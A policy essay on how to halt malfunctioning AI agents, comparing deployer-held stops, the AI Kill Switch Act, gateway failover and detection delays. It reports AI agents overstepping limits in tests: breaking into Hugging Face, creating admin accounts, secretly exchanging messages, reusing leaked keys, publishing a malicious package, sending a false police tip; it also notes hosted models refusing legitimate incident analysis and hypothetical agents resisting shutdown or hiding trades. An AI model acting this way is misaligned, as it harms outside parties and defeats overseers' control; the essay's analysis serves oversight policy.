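Local knowledge helps only if the deployer uses it. MuleSoft's detector comes with definitions for leaks of personal data, agents that gain powers they shouldn't have, and *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in the text an agent reads. It has none for duplicate orders, so the retailer would have to write its own rule. If a customer adds no rules, the detector passes every request. An agent that an employee set up without telling anyone would probably bypass the gateway.

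Even diligent deployers may become less attentive over time. Chan and colleagues expect people to ignore alerts that come too often and to trust automated systems without checking them. Monitoring also costs money. Shavit and colleagues calculated that using the same model to check everything an agent writes could double the cost of running the agent, or more than double it. This gives businesses that compete on price a reason to monitor less.

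Detection is difficult for specialists too. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring on forty simulated attacks, half went undetected in all ten trials and only eight were caught every time. Anthropic designed those attacks for the test, and duplicate blenders should be easier to spot, but few retailers have Anthropic's expertise.

Better remedies could make deployers more careless. Chan and colleagues propose *rollbacks*, which void or undo an agent's actions, for example by reversing a payment. If the retailer could return every unwanted blender for free, it would have less reason to watch its agents, and the supplier would bear the cost. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance terms that leave part of each loss with the user. They also expect merchants to resist rollbacks, since orders that customers can undo make demand harder to predict.

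Other deployers are absent or dishonest. A shop can close for the weekend or go bankrupt while its agents are still running. The spies whose accounts Anthropic banned in 2025 were also deployers, and nobody could have relied on them to stop their own agents. Someone else has to act in such cases, and Shavit and colleagues left open when an outsider has the right to do so.

Some faults are common to thousands of deployers. Chan and colleagues note that a deployer can't observe what its agent does to other people's agents. Suppliers are better placed to notice a shared fault, because one that sells to two hundred retailers would see duplicate orders from many of them at once, although it might not know that the retailers' agents all run on the same model.

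Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents a separate entrance to an online service, called an *agent channel*. A supplier could close it during an incident while human buyers continued to order. They also propose that agents and their trading partners file incident reports. But when they wrote in early 2025, civil society groups were collecting incident reports and no mechanism committed governments or companies to respond to them.

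### What would make this view fail

The case for having deployers hold the stops would fail if they had working stops and still left harmful agents running. Perez's incidents can't show whether deployers would do this, because there was usually no technical means to stop the agents. Perez proposes a duty to maintain a stop at every site where someone could halt an agent, which would let the deployer act first while leaving the developer able to stop the agent too.

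The view is weakest where the harm falls on other people. The retailer has good reason to stop its agents buying blenders it can't sell, but a trading firm has less reason to stop agents that are pushing prices in its favour. The view also fails for faults shared by agents at different businesses, unless suppliers or a reporting body can recognise them as quickly as a developer could.

The case for deployer-held stops also depends on the deployer having time to act first. If a retailer's agent places a duplicate order every ten minutes, there is time for a phone call. Knight Capital's staff were present and knew their own systems, but they still made the fault worse.

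## The case for public orders that developers carry out

When a trading firm's agents push prices in its favour, the model developer profits too, because it earns money from every request the agents send. The investors who lose on the other side of the trades have no contract with either company. Supporters of public orders therefore want a public authority to decide when agents have to stop. The developer, which has the servers and engineers, would maintain the mechanism for halting agents and use it when ordered to.

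Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, compares such orders to product recalls. Lieu (2026) points out in *AI is already too powerful* that US agencies already order contaminated food off the shelves and defective cars back for repair. In these recalls, the manufacturer carries out the regulator's decision.

Perez's incident data give this view some support. Government bodies ordered 58 of the 241 stops and courts ordered 41, while built-in technical stops accounted for only 32. Perez also looked at incidents that could have been stopped if someone had had the means or authority. Among those where the harm was economic, legal authority was missing in 128 cases and technology in 11. This is weak evidence about trading agents, because few of these cases involved agents. Perez also counted harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap by convention, which raises the legal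 figure.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July as H.R. 9917. According to Perez, it is the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system that is already running.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers the technology to others through an API or hosted service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill would presumably cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The home-goods retailer would be exempt, since it uses the model only for its own purchasing. A cloud company that resells a model might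 be covered if it earned enough from it, which would help where the developer can't see the customers' requests. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions every year, so the thresholds could change.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing answers, end users' access to it, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the technology down. Either the company or the Secretary could identify the account or pattern to suspend. For example, the Secretary could name the faulty purchasing program that three hundred retailers had bought. The developer would then need a filter to block that program's traffic, and the legal duty wouldn't make that filter any easier to write.

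The Secretary would also have to consider requiring a graduated set of measures for when there is a credible risk of a serious incident. The developer might slow the model down, restrict one of its capabilities, suspend it, or move the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The bill calls this a "deployment-corrections framework", the term O'Brien, Ee and Williams used in 2023. Moving to an earlier version would help the retailer most, since its agents could go on paying suppliers with last month's model. But the Secretary could leave these measures out of the final rule after considering them.

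The Secretary can issue an order to a developer only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred; a risk alone is not enough. The bill defines four kinds of covered incident.

| What has happened | Minimum harm | A possible example in commerce |
|---|---|---|
| The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down | None | A buying agent starts a second copy of itself when the retailer tells it to stop |
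| The system does something its developer or operator did not intend | Ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage | A faulty model update makes agents at hundreds of retailers repeat their orders |
| The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | None | A trading agent leaves some of its trades out of the log that its supervisors read |
| The system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls loss of control | None | An agent raises its own spending limit so that a purchase goes through |

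None of these counts if it happens during structured testing. Otherwise, the developer must report an incident within fifteen days of learning of it. The Secretary acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The order must be proportionate to the incident and may require any of the four actions that the company must be able to take.

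The developer must then preserve the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and the records of how the system ran. It must also warn operators and users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. CISA checks compliance by audit or inspection. Perez notes that no other American proposal includes this duty to preserve evidence. With this evidence preserved, investigators could run the old weights again to determine whether the duplicate blender orders came from the model update or from the retailers' software.

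The developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The developer can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within sixty days of the order. A mistaken order could last a week before the developer got an answer from the Secretary, and longer if the case went to court. Only the company that received the order can use these procedures, so the retailer would have to rely on its developer to contest it.

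Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. At $20 million a day, a company that only just met the revenue threshold would owe a year's revenue from the technology after twenty-five days. A developer with revenues in the tens of billions could afford to disobey for much longer.

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the newly elected members take their seats in January. Otherwise the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, but Democrats will then control the House, and Lieu, whom they elected caucus chair on 18 November, will help set its agenda. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on overseeing advanced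 AI. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reports, and Lieu has said he would reject federal standards that prevent states from setting stricter ones.

### What a better order would contain

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would also have required a shutdown capability but left the developer to decide when to use it. The developer of a large model would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the model, any training still under way, and every modified version that the developer controlled. It would also have had to specify in advance the conditions for a shutdown. Some operators of computing clusters would have needed a similar capability.

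SB 1047 covered the harm from a shutdown more carefully than the AI Kill Switch Act does. It would have required the developer to consider whether shutting down the model might disrupt critical infrastructure. If a hospital ordered its medicines through the same model that was sending retailers too many blenders, the developer would have had to consider the hospital before withdrawing the model. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consider disruption to infrastructure when writing the general rules, but its clause on emergency orders mentions only proportionality. A sensible official would probably consider the hospital when judging proportionality, although the text doesn't say so.

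NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected in *Flicking the Kill Switch on California's AI Leadership* that SB 1047 imposed strict requirements based on hypothetical risks while the science of AI safety was still young. After the Hugging Face break-in, it became much harder to argue that the risks were hypothetical.

Perez's own proposals go further than either bill. They would pair the duty to maintain a stop at every site with a duty to use it when ordered. For the retailer's fleet, both duties would bind the developer, the cloud company that hosts the purchasing program, and the operator of any gateway between the agents and their tools. Perez argues that no single company can guarantee a complete halt, so these companies would also have to agree on a plan before the agents start work.

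The Conficker worm, a malicious program that began spreading in November 2008, shows why Perez doesn't want to rely on goodwill. Containing it took antivirus firms, internet service providers and the organisations that register web addresses, all working as volunteers. One participant later said the group couldn't force anyone to do anything, because members would quit. An order to stop a fleet of agents might need cooperation from just as many companies, and some would lose money by obeying.

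Perez would let the responsible agency issue emergency orders to hosting services, gateways and computing providers when necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. Each order would identify the activity to be stopped, give reasons and limit the disruption to other users. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was needed. It would also state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that they have been met. Those affected could obtain prompt review.

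The AI Kill Switch Act already has a review procedure, but its orders have no expiry date or conditions for resumption. Those omissions could matter more to the retailer than the appeal. If it knew that an order would lapse in three days, it could bring in temporary buyers and keep its suppliers informed. With no end date, it would have to decide whether to move all sixty agents to another developer's model.

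Perez also wants a check on where stop commands come from, because a system that obeys anyone who sounds official is easy to hijack. With a forged order, a trading firm could shut down its competitors' agents when stopping would hurt them most.

### The argument for a statute

In June 2026, American officials stopped Claude Fable 5 by using export controls, without a law written for the purpose. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal basis plausible but doubtful in places, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers who use American software over the internet, and it was unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. Rozenshtein argues that Congress has to supply standards and a process if the government is going to switch models on and off as national-security assets.

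Lieu draws the same lesson, writing that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." The government had to improvise, with no defined thresholds and no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown.

Some developers also want such a law, at least in principle. Days before the order arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay quoted by Rozenshtein that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessment showed that its risks were unacceptable. He also called for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. While contesting the order, Anthropic still accepted, according to Perez, that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

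Amodei's proposal would let the government act on an assessment, before anything had gone wrong, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would allow orders only after an incident. The sponsors' descriptions of the bill make this difference less clear. Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), described a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", and presented the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face break-in and the dangerous hacking abilities of Anthropic's models.

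As the bill is written, the Secretary probably couldn't have issued an order in either case. The complaint against Claude Fable 5 concerned a demonstrated way around the model's safeguards, which isn't an incident under the bill. The Hugging Face break-in began during a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't yet released. A lawyer could argue that agents attacking an outside company are no longer part of a test, but the bill doesn't define structured testing clearly enough to settle the question.

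### Objections to giving officials the power

Some opponents expect politicians to abuse the power to order a shutdown. Townhall warned in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab* (2026) that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". The events of June 2026 make this worry hard to dismiss. Rozenshtein reports that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over a Pentagon blacklisting, that it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that the Secretary of Defense celebrated the order. The government and Anthropic also disagreed about how serious the weakness was, and outsiders had no published findings to judge by when asking whether the order was a reasonable precaution or a punishment.

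Supporters can answer that this happened without a statute, and that the bill would require an incident, a proportionate response, a report to Congress and access to a court. That would be an improvement, but the bill wouldn't repeal the export rules, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could still use them. The bill's definition of loss of control is also very broad. An agent that raises its own spending limit from $500 to $600 without permission arguably meets it. The proportionality requirement should prevent a national shutdown over a $100 increase, but the developer would have to comply with an order before challenging it. Perez's requirement for written reasons and an expiry date would do more to deter officials from using a pretext, because they would have to defend the order again each time they renewed it.

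Another worry is that well-meaning officials would know too little. CISA has lost roughly a third of its staff since the beginning of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), and the president's budget proposed cutting as many as 766 more jobs. The agency's acting director has since told employees of plans to hire. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article against the bill, argues that it gives CISA too much discretion and that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous a rogue agent is. The second criticism seems right in commerce, where a small developer's model could cause chaos in one commodity market without earning anything close to $500 million.

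The agency has some relevant work under way. Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* mentions a classified system for judging which AI models are powerful enough to need scrutiny. In *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026), legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue that governments should build this kind of capacity aggressively now, while the risks are still uncertain. This is a good argument for hiring people, but it doesn't make an understaffed agency ready to give orders when the first rules would be due, ninety days after a bill passes. Cybersecurity expertise also isn't much help in deciding whether a wave of kitchenware orders is caused by a fault or by a sale.

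Perez would widen the evidence that officials receive. In proposals aimed mainly at EU law, Perez would have deployers report serious incidents to the public authority and the company that supplied the system at the same time. If a deployer provided credible evidence, the authority would have to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, only the covered company must report, so officials would hear first from the business with the most to lose from a shutdown. The retailer and its suppliers could still call CISA, but the agency wouldn't have to act on what they reported.

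An American order would also have limited reach. In an August interview that Lieu's office republished as *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. Lieu called this "a difficult problem" and left open the possibility of including such models in an alert system later. The bill's text may reach slightly further, since it seems to cover a large company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers and meets the cost and revenue thresholds. Perez's orders to hosting services would also reach smaller hosts, but neither those orders nor the bill would stop a trading firm that runs a Chinese model on its own machines.

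The power could even push customers toward models outside American control. CyberScoop asks which foreign government would want to run American agents if the developer must keep a remote switch ready. European governments already worry that Washington could turn off their technology. Developers can already refuse requests, so the bill wouldn't create this dependence on them, but it would make a government shutdown easier to imagine. Each customer who left would also make the next order less useful.

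CyberScoop's main complaint is that attackers could exploit a required switch. It compares the bill with the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip a year later. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article by a group of lawyers and technologists, also warns of new risks to infrastructure and prefers rigorous testing and secure design. The Clipper Chip comparison is weak for models that run on the developer's own servers, because the developer can refuse a request there without a secret entrance to the retailer's software, and developers suspend accounts every day. Forged or stolen commands are still a real risk, and the bill does not specifically require orders to be authenticated.

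### Would an order arrive before $100 million was lost?

The damage trigger can't work earlier than that, because the loss must already have happened. Suppose a faulty model update makes one agent at each of 200 retailers order 300 blenders every ten minutes, at $40 each. Their combined orders would total $14.4 million an hour and pass $100 million in about seven hours. Losses would grow more slowly, because suppliers could cancel many of the orders and the shops could sell some of the blenders. If a quarter of the value were eventually lost, it would take about 28 hours to reach the $100 million threshold. Nobody would know when that happened, since each retailer would see only its own losses and the developer wouldn't see the refunds. The bill also doesn't specify whether the Secretary may add up small losses at separate businesses.

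Trading is much faster. If Knight Capital's losses in 2012 built up evenly, they passed $100 million after about ten minutes. Even OpenAI's thirty-minute rule for pausing its own agents would have been too slow. An order that requires a formal finding and consultation with two other senior officials would have come far too late.

The loss-of-control trigger could work sooner because it requires no minimum loss. It would cover an agent that rewrites its own spending limit, and the concealment trigger would cover one that hides its trades. Ordinary mistakes are harder to fit under the definition of loss of control. The blender agent is still working to keep the shelves full, as the retailer wants, but has misread a message. Officials could stretch the definition to cover it, but that would use the discretion that worries the bill's opponents.

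A market can also fail when every agent does what it was told and none hides anything or pursues a goal of its own. If fifty firms instruct their agents to sell a share when it falls by 5%, one large sale can set off the first few agents, whose sales set off the others until the price collapses. The Secretary would have to wait for $100 million in damage and then argue that nobody intended the collapse, even though each firm intended its own sale.

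Foreign laws that let governments act earlier don't fill this gap. Perez describes a South Korean law that lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown, but only to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model, but that is too broad a remedy for a fault in one market.

Before the threshold is reached, the bill would mainly ensure that developers could suspend a faulty pattern of use, but they would still decide whether to do so. A public authority could act faster only if it had set the conditions beforehand, as the Market Access Rule does for brokers, so that software could apply them without waiting for an official.

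Perez also suggests that, for certain actions, the law could require a delay between the instruction and its irreversible effect, such as a hold on a transfer before it settles. An overnight hold on unusually large orders would give the retailer, the developer or an official until morning to notice the blender orders, and would barely affect the shops. Perez would limit holds to actions whose potential harm justifies the delay, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous. A firm that has just bought shares and must sell futures to hedge them would need such an exception.

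## Does cutting off the model stop the agents?

Suppose the faulty kitchenware agent places one correct blender order at 9:20 and repeats it every ten minutes. Someone notices, and the developer revokes the kitchenware agents' API key at 10:00. Revoking the key doesn't undo anything the agent has already started, and the agent program may be able to use another model to make its decisions.

### The first hour after the key stops working

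A second before the cutoff at ten, the model returns an instruction to order another 300 blenders. The agent program already has the instruction, so it logs in to the supplier and places the order. When it sends the supplier's confirmation to the developer, it gets an error and may retry a few times. No order goes out at 10:10. The cutoff has ended the fault within ten minutes, but the retailer has ordered 1,200 blenders too many, at a cost of $48,000 ($40 each).

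The other thirty-nine kitchenware agents stop wherever they happened to be.

| Under way at 10:00 | What happens without the model | What someone has to do |
|---|---|---|
| An agent has accepted a quote for kettles but hasn't scheduled the payment | The supplier ships the kettles and sends an invoice | Find the invoice and pay it |
| An agent has asked four suppliers to price saucepans | The quotes arrive and expire unread | Choose one in time, or ask again |
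| A payment for toasters is due at noon | The bank makes the payment | Nothing, unless the order was a mistake |
| An agent has set up a weekly order for coffee filters | The supplier ships them every week | Review the order before stock piles up |
| An agent has offered to buy a supplier's last woks at 5% off | The supplier accepts at 10:30 and starts packing | Honour an offer that no person at the retailer made, or try to withdraw it |

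The retailer's staff have to do all this work, comparing the agents' records with what the suppliers think they have agreed. If two-thirds of the four hundred open orders are for kitchenware and each of those takes three minutes to check, the work will take about thirteen hours.

OpenAI had more to clean up in July 2026, after agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Hugging Face also had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. Withdrawing the first agents' model wouldn't have kept other agents from using what was left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found access keys from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator rights on OpenAI's systems.

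An agent's actions can affect people who have never heard of it. In a security test that went wrong, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The Decoder reports that fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package in about an hour, before PyPI's own security systems removed it. Cutting off Claude during that hour would have stopped it from using the credentials the package stole, but only PyPI could take the package down.

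### How failover keeps an agent running

The blender agent stopped at 10:10 because its program had nowhere else to send its requests. But many of the gateways that carry agents' requests can automatically send them elsewhere.

When the developer rejects the kitchenware key, its servers return an error code. Bifrost, one such gateway, uses the code to choose its response. If the developer's servers are having temporary trouble, it can wait and retry the same key. If the developer has rejected the key, it immediately tries another from the customer's pool. If the retailer had put both of its keys in one pool, the forty kitchenware agents would switch to the furniture agents' key and send the next blender order at 10:10, still served by the developer that had just cut them off. If every key fails, Bifrost sends the request to the next company on the retailer's list "whatever the error", with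 a few exceptions, and the order still goes out on time.

Even a refusal of a single request can trigger a switch to another model. According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, the company's service by default tries the customer's next model after any error, including a refusal on content grounds. Its example lists a Claude model first and MythoMax, an older open-weight model, second. Some agent programs can switch without a gateway. Nous Research's *Fallback Providers* explains how to give the company's Hermes agent its own list of backups.

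Revoking the key would stop some agents, such as those built with a toolkit from YourGPT. The toolkit switches models after a server fault but not after a rejected key, because its makers regard a bad key as the customer's own mistake. An outage at the developer would therefore not stop these agents. A developer that revokes a key usually can't know whether the software using it will stop or switch to another model.

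The second model gets most of what the first one had, including the retailer's instructions, the order history and the supplier's automatic reply, so what happens next depends on where the fault lies. According to *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*, the documentation of another gateway, LiteLLM, the second model may not see all of the first one's reasoning, because some developers encrypt it so that no other company can read it. LiteLLM drops the encrypted part and sometimes keeps a readable summary, and the second model has to reason afresh.

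If the first model was misreading the supplier's replies, failover may solve the problem. The second model correctly interprets the same replies as repeated confirmations and stops ordering, while the other thirty-nine agents keep working throughout. This is a better result than the cutoff alone would have produced, although a summary that wrongly lists the order as rejected could pass the mistake on to the second model.

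If the fault is in the agent program, cutting off the model won't stop an agent that fails over to another model. Suppose the program fails to save the supplier's confirmations. Any competent model would look at the record, see no blenders on order, and buy three hundred more. Failover would also keep an agent running if it is doing something harmful because its owner told it to.

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 fits the first pattern. The government objected to a weakness in that model's safeguards, so customers whose requests moved to a different model were no longer using the one with that weakness. A ban on a spy's account fits the second pattern, because the spy's task is just as harmful on another company's model.

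Gateways don't distinguish between these situations, and staff may not be able to tell them apart from the logs later. Bifrost logs the error type and code for every switch but omits the developer's message, since such messages sometimes contain keys or customers' text. If the developer had written "we stopped this agent because it keeps repeating an order", the log entry for the switch wouldn't include it.

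### What developers would have to agree on

Cutting off an agent that can switch to another developer's model won't stop it unless the second developer refuses it too. But to the second developer, the agent's first request looks like an ordinary one from a paying customer. The request uses a different API key, and the second developer wouldn't recognize any code that the first used to identify the agent.

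Developers would therefore need a shared way to identify an agent. They would also need an error code that means "stopped for safety, do not send elsewhere", so that a gateway could distinguish a safety stop from an unpaid bill. Bifrost already lets customers install plug-ins that can mark an error so that the gateway doesn't try another model, and it suggests this for security and compliance. A retailer that wants its faulty agents to stop would have good reason to install such a plug-in, but a spy would leave it out.

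An agreement that didn't depend on the customer would be much harder to reach. The second developer would want evidence before turning away business, and most of that evidence would be the customer's private messages. If one developer cut off the retailer by mistake, all the others would too. Competitors that agreed to shut out the same customer could also face a complaint under competition law. Developers might agree on a short list of clear cases, such as agents caught breaking into computers, but probably not on duplicate orders.

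Model developers are a long way from a system in which they all refuse the same agent within seconds. They have not yet agreed on when to tell each other what went wrong. In September 2026, Nightingale Collective reported finding about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki, written by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were using the site to exchange messages. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI confirmed the incident and said that model makers needed to define standards for when they share such cases.

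Of the six places where someone can halt an agent, only the interfaces to its tools are unaffected by failover to another model. If the retailer closes the supplier login, the agent can't use it, whichever model it runs on. Whoever orders a cutoff therefore has good reason to ask the deployer, the supplier or the payment company to act at the same time.

### Models that no developer can withdraw

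A retailer could keep an open-weight model on its own computers as the last backup for its agents, and no outside company could refuse requests sent to that model. How much this limits developers' ability to stop agents depends on how capable open-weight models are and how many agents use them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) predicts that many models from other organisations, including open-source ones, will "soon" match the abilities OpenAI's agents showed in July. So OpenAI thought open models were not far behind, but it gave no figures or dates.

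Hugging Face's response to the break-in is better evidence of what these models could already do. Its staff wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours a job that would usually take days.

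The hosted models' developers had in effect refused service to a determined customer with a legitimate need, who then found a substitute. Someone with malicious aims could do the same. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. This is sensible for defenders, but each company that does it will have a model that no developer can switch off.

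Reading quotes and ordering blenders is also much easier than reconstructing a break-in, so a model some way behind the best would probably do it well enough. The lag between open and hosted models therefore gives some protection against agents that need the most advanced skills, but almost none against an ordinary buying agent that malfunctions.

The survey by Staufer and colleagues suggests that a cutoff would affect most commercial products, at least at first. However, it recorded the models that products normally use, not the backups that customers set up. It also left out companies that build agents for their own use. These companies have the most freedom to switch to an open-weight model and don't have to tell anyone when they do, so the share of agents running on open-weight models is hard to measure.

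One proposal would control these models through the hardware they run on. Axios describes a 2024 plan from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that work only with a valid authorisation. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank believes that they need to be harder to get around and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate. Even then, disabling a chip would stop everything else on the machine along with the model.

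### How long faults go unnoticed

The retailer example optimistically assumes that the developer can act after forty minutes. In several cases from 2026, people stopped the activity quickly once they knew about it, but finding out took days, weeks or months.

The clearest case involved people misusing an API key. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained the key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The access stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped Anthropic off in April. Anthropic contained it within ninety minutes of finding out.

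OpenAI took longer with its own agents. They entered Hugging Face's live systems on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face had spotted them with security software that uses a language model to sort alerts. It announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected any of its data.

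OpenAI controlled the model, the servers and the agents, but it played no part in stopping the intrusion at Hugging Face. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network led its staff to begin shutting down the tests. The next day, a week after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion, they sent it some credentials found among the agents' files. Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced.

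OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to stop the tests. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff investigated and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, OpenAI took the affected system offline but resumed testing two days later. Each time, nobody with the authority to stop the tests understood how serious the signs were.

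Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it quickly stopped the active tests, but finding every copy of the model took longer. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. Six days later they found another version still running with little traffic, and shut it down too. A developer withdrawing a commercial model from several cloud companies might run into the same problem.

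OpenAI has since changed its rules. It aims to send an alert within thirty minutes of detecting something worrying, and it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within thirty minutes of a serious alert. If both steps took the full time, the pause would come an hour after detection. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert, and it eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic for severe problems.

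OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI knew what to look for when it made this estimate. The comparison is still useful because OpenAI had not been running these monitors on the tests. Detection may work better for commercial agents, which run under more of OpenAI's safeguards. Hugging Face also made changes, and severe alerts now reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

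Anthropic has had similar delays. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes actions Claude shouldn't have taken on real websites, including US federal, state and local government sites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each government agency.

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), it submitted the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip never reached a detective, but only because it was flagged as spam. Cutting off the model in September would not have stopped the tip, because the agent had finished its task in July. *Anthropic Says Claude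 Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic instead removed live web access from its internal tests.

Victims don't always notice an intrusion either. In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. None of the organisations had detected the break-ins, according to Fortune (2026). In one case, the model stopped by itself after concluding that the system wasn't part of the test.

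Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, that came to light only in August. Anthropic had missed it in its first search, which covered about 141,000 records of the model's work. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. So a developer can have a complete record of an agent's actions and still need months to find a serious incident in it.

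The most promising response is to block an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, so that action leaves nothing to clean up. It also ends the task and alerts a person. But these behaviors give the classifier a clear pattern to look for, and a duplicate order for blenders would not.

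### Timed drills

Measurement could settle much of the disagreement about cutoffs. The model gateway LiteLLM already advises its customers to check their failover by causing a real error in a test environment and sending a normal request. Its logs record which model the program requested, which one responded, and how many backups the gateway tried. Businesses run this test to make sure their agents keep working, but it would also show how badly a cutoff fails to stop them.

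The retailer could run a copy of its purchasing system with simulated suppliers, revoke the key at a set time, and count the agents' actions over the next hour. If the forty kitchenware agents normally take 800 actions an hour, 40 actions after the cutoff would mean that 5% of the activity survived, or 95% if failover keeps them running and they take 760. The retailer should also record when the last order went out and how many hours its staff needed to clean up afterward. It could then repeat the test with the whole account suspended, with the model withdrawn, and with the supplier login closed at the same moment as the cutoff.

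If revoking the model key stopped most agent activity across many businesses, that would support the case for making developers the main halt layer. If most activity continued until the login was closed, deployers and payment companies would have the better claim to that role, and public orders would need to reach them as well as developers. A separate drill would have to test detection by planting a fault without warning the people who monitor the agents and timing how long they took to find it.

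Claude Fable 5 was unavailable to most of its users for more than two weeks in June 2026, which was in effect a large test of a cutoff. Gateways around the world must have received requests for it during that time. If the companies that run those gateways kept their logs, they could publish the share of those requests that another model answered, without cutting anyone off.

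## Can a cutoff be confined to the agents at fault?

The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 covered only foreigners' access, but American customers lost the model too. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this as the first time a government had forced a developer to withdraw a model from general use. No agent had malfunctioned. The US government was worried about what people might get the model to do, so the case can't show whether a developer can pick out a faulty agent. But it does show in detail how a restriction on some users came to apply to everyone.

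### How a ban on foreigners reached everyone

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that used it to find software weaknesses before attackers did.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what followed. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave officials a report on a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies also called the administration that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, and at one o'clock on Friday 12 June they phoned to give it ninety minutes to do so. A formal letter arrived in the late afternoon. Users lost access at about ten that night, some nine hours after the phone call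 and less than five after the letter.

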